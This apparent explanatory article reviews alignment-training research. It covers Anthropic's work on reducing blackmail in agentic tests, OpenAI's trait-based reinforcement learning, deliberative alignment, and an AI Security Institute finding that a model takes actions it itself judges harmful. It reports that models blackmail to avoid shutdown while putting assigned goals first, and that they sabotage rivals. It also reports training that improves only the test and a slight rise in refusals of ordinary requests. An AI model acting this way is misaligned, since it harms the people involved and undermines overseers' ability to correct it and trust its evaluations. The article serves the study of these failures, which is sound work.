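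In all these datasets, the reasons are explanations addressed to the user. The researchers had turned off the separate chain of thought.

The advice result is the most interesting because a model trained only to give advice behaved better when it had to act. The training contained no examples of an assistant resisting blackmail, so the model must have learned something more general.

### When training improves only the test

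Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, is sensible, but they object to it when a test is meant to reveal a broader fault. In a shorter account of the work, Anthropic reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail significantly but didn't improve results on a held-out automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct.

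Training could make the test uninformative. A low blackmail rate is reassuring if it indicates how a model behaves in other tempting situations. If training changes the blackmail rate and little else, the fault remains and the developer loses a way of noticing it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the test-like scenarios.

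The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence, because all the versions started from the same model. On an older form of the automated assessment, the version trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of those trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Both Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have recognised it from reading about it. Later models may have, which makes Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on these tests less impressive.

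A test can become less informative if developers use it to choose between datasets, even if they never train on it. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets by their scores on the three dilemmas. They also told the program that generated the advice scenarios what their concern was: a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. So although the advice is very different in form from the tests, they designed it with the same fault in mind. The broader assessment is therefore particularly important, because it covers faults that the advice didn't target.

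### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution more directly. They had Claude write documents that discussed or quoted the constitution in the style of ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on these documents and stories, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations to act as an assistant. With a large training set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

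That figure is for the blackmail test alone, so it can't be compared with the averages in the table. The method seems to need far more text than the advice did. One set of over 300 million tokens reduced blackmail from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more text.

The stories didn't target blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. Fiction let the researchers include a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. They made many of the characters psychologically healthy, able to set boundaries and stay calm under criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

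A model trained in this way might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues think their models did more than memorise it, because those that recalled its contents better also blackmailed less. But those models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour independently. Further reinforcement learning improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values.

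Throughout further reinforcement learning on harmlessness, models that had read the documents first continued to behave better than a model that hadn't. This matters because a developer can't use a method whose effect disappears in the next stage of training.

### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense, and that showing it the behaviour is not enough. Their results are consistent with this, but the datasets also differed in ways other than their reasons.

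Even the transcripts of plain good conduct contained some reasons. In one published example, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing vessels refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is therefore between transcripts with a little ethical discussion and transcripts with much more. The extra instruction also changed what the assistant did. In an example written with the instruction, the assistant plans to document an unfair performance test and raise the problem through proper channels. A model trained on that transcript would learn a better course of action as well as a better justification.

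The figure of 19 per cent is harder to explain if reasons are what matters. Before the final rewriting step, the answers already gave advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude had drafted them with a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. They presumably gave reasons too, yet training on them barely improved on the original 22 per cent. Perhaps only good reasons help, or perhaps the rewriting improved something else, such as the advice itself.

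In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts, but no reasons, to training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in ordinary chat. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Misconduct in the three dilemmas still fell slightly but significantly faster during training than it did with the original tasks. This would be expected if the original fault came from training that was too uniform, since a model that had learned good conduct only in plain chat would be less likely to carry it over to a setting with tools.

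A cleaner test of whether the reasons matter would use the same scenarios and actions twice, once with sound reasons and once with equally long and well-written but irrelevant ones, but none of these comparisons does this.

Reasons may help by showing a model which character to imitate, even if the model does not work out its conduct from them. If bad advice can strengthen a bad character, as the persona account of emergent misalignment holds, good advice might strengthen a good one. Suppose one character would refuse to sabotage a rival because sabotage is wrong, and another because it saw nothing to gain. A refusal without a reason fits both characters, but a refusal with an ethical reason fits the first much better. This could explain why stories work. It would also fit the finding that Wang and colleagues could easily repair a misaligned model using secure code, which taught no ethics,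 although undoing a recent change may be easier than filling a gap in the original training.

Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. They would like other laboratories to repeat the work because the results may depend on details of Anthropic's training.

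The way the developers reached their remedies is easier to assess. They listed possible causes, ran experiments to choose between them, and then tried many versions of a solution on a test unlike the training data. Based on the diagnosis, they looked for solutions in settings with tools and in the stories a model absorbs during pretraining. They then measured which dataset worked best, and some of the results surprised them. Their understanding of how the training had fallen short contributed to the result, and the model's understanding of good conduct may have contributed as well.

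### Rewarding good conduct directly

OpenAI improved a model's behaviour broadly without separately trying to teach it reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good response should do and which mistakes it should avoid. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

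The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI had built for other purposes, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and declined by a statistically significant amount on 3. On the 16 evaluations that used real user data, where a model is less likely to suspect that it is being tested, it improved on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. It also refused ordinary requests slightly more often, at 2.7 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent.

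In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

The researchers also trained a model on the same varied conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what training rewarded, not just on exposure to a variety of difficult situations. This is some evidence that variety alone doesn't explain Anthropic's results.

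OpenAI's model may have learned reasons as it improved. Some of the rewarded traits concern honesty about one's own uncertainty and reasoning, so a response that explained itself well could earn a higher score. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen any useful reasons that a model writes down on the way to a good answer. Still, the result shows that developers don't have to write out the reasons in advance, as long as they can recognise a good answer well enough to reward it.

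### Deliberative alignment

An earlier OpenAI method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to apply written rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the process in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety rules, and the model works through the rules in its chain of thought before answering. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts, use a scoring model to discard poor examples, and fine-tune on the rest. They often follow this with reinforcement learning. Because the rules are no longer in the prompt, the trained model has to recall the relevant one by itself.

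Anthropic similarly used an instruction that it later deleted. But a rule against giving instructions for making weapons specifies what a model should do, while the constitution is also meant to explain why. In deliberative alignment, the model also reasons about the rule before it answers, so that reasoning could affect the answer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment did better than earlier methods. It also cites a later study in which simple reasoning made models about as safe, so long deliberation may not be necessary. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticises work in this tradition because fine-tuning gives equal importance to the rules and the analysis that follows them. A model might therefore become better at citing rules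 than at deciding how they apply.

Pathmanathan and Huang independently tested the method on six small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This was not an exact replication, because the small models learned from the reasoning of stronger models, whereas OpenAI's original version could train a model on its own reasoning. The small models picked up the stronger models' style of reasoning but still complied with some harmful requests, even after reinforcement learning. Their unsafe answers usually contained reasoning too.

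Many of these failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to a request that a model had failed on, often more than half were safe. The trained model's activations were also closer to the original model's when it gave unsafe answers. Always choosing the answer whose activations were least similar to the original model's reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three safety tests, but it also somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

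Pathmanathan and Huang infer that the unsafe answers come from tendencies the model had before this training. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar view of Claude's blackmail in a different way. If both are right, teaching a model to reason about safety adds a new way of responding without removing the old one, which the model can still revert to.

### Judging an action harmful and taking it anyway

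A model may state a reason and not act on it. In a typical response that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce from the blackmail test, the model notes that using private information as leverage could count as blackmail, but puts its assigned goal first. After training on advice, a model rejected the same option as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and concluded that the company had the right to shut it down. The training seems to have changed how much weight the model gave the objection more than its ability to state it. However, a model's written reasons may leave out what determined its choice, so the second response's better argument is weaker evidence than its better conduct.

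In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report the UK's AI Security Institute published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often took an action during a simulated task even when it said, if asked separately, that the action would harm real people. They found this to a lesser extent in other models. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the training details needed to check this.

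As of May 2026, Anthropic had used its new methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 had probably received some training of this kind. If so, the training was not enough to make the model act on its own stated judgment. Nobody has compared Mythos 5 with a version that lacked this training, so the finding doesn't show that teaching reasons is useless.

Kutasov and colleagues noticed a related gap in their own models. After training on the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. They take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the character the training describes. A developer could get excellent answers from such a model about Claude's values and still not know how it would behave when given a goal, tools and several hours to work.
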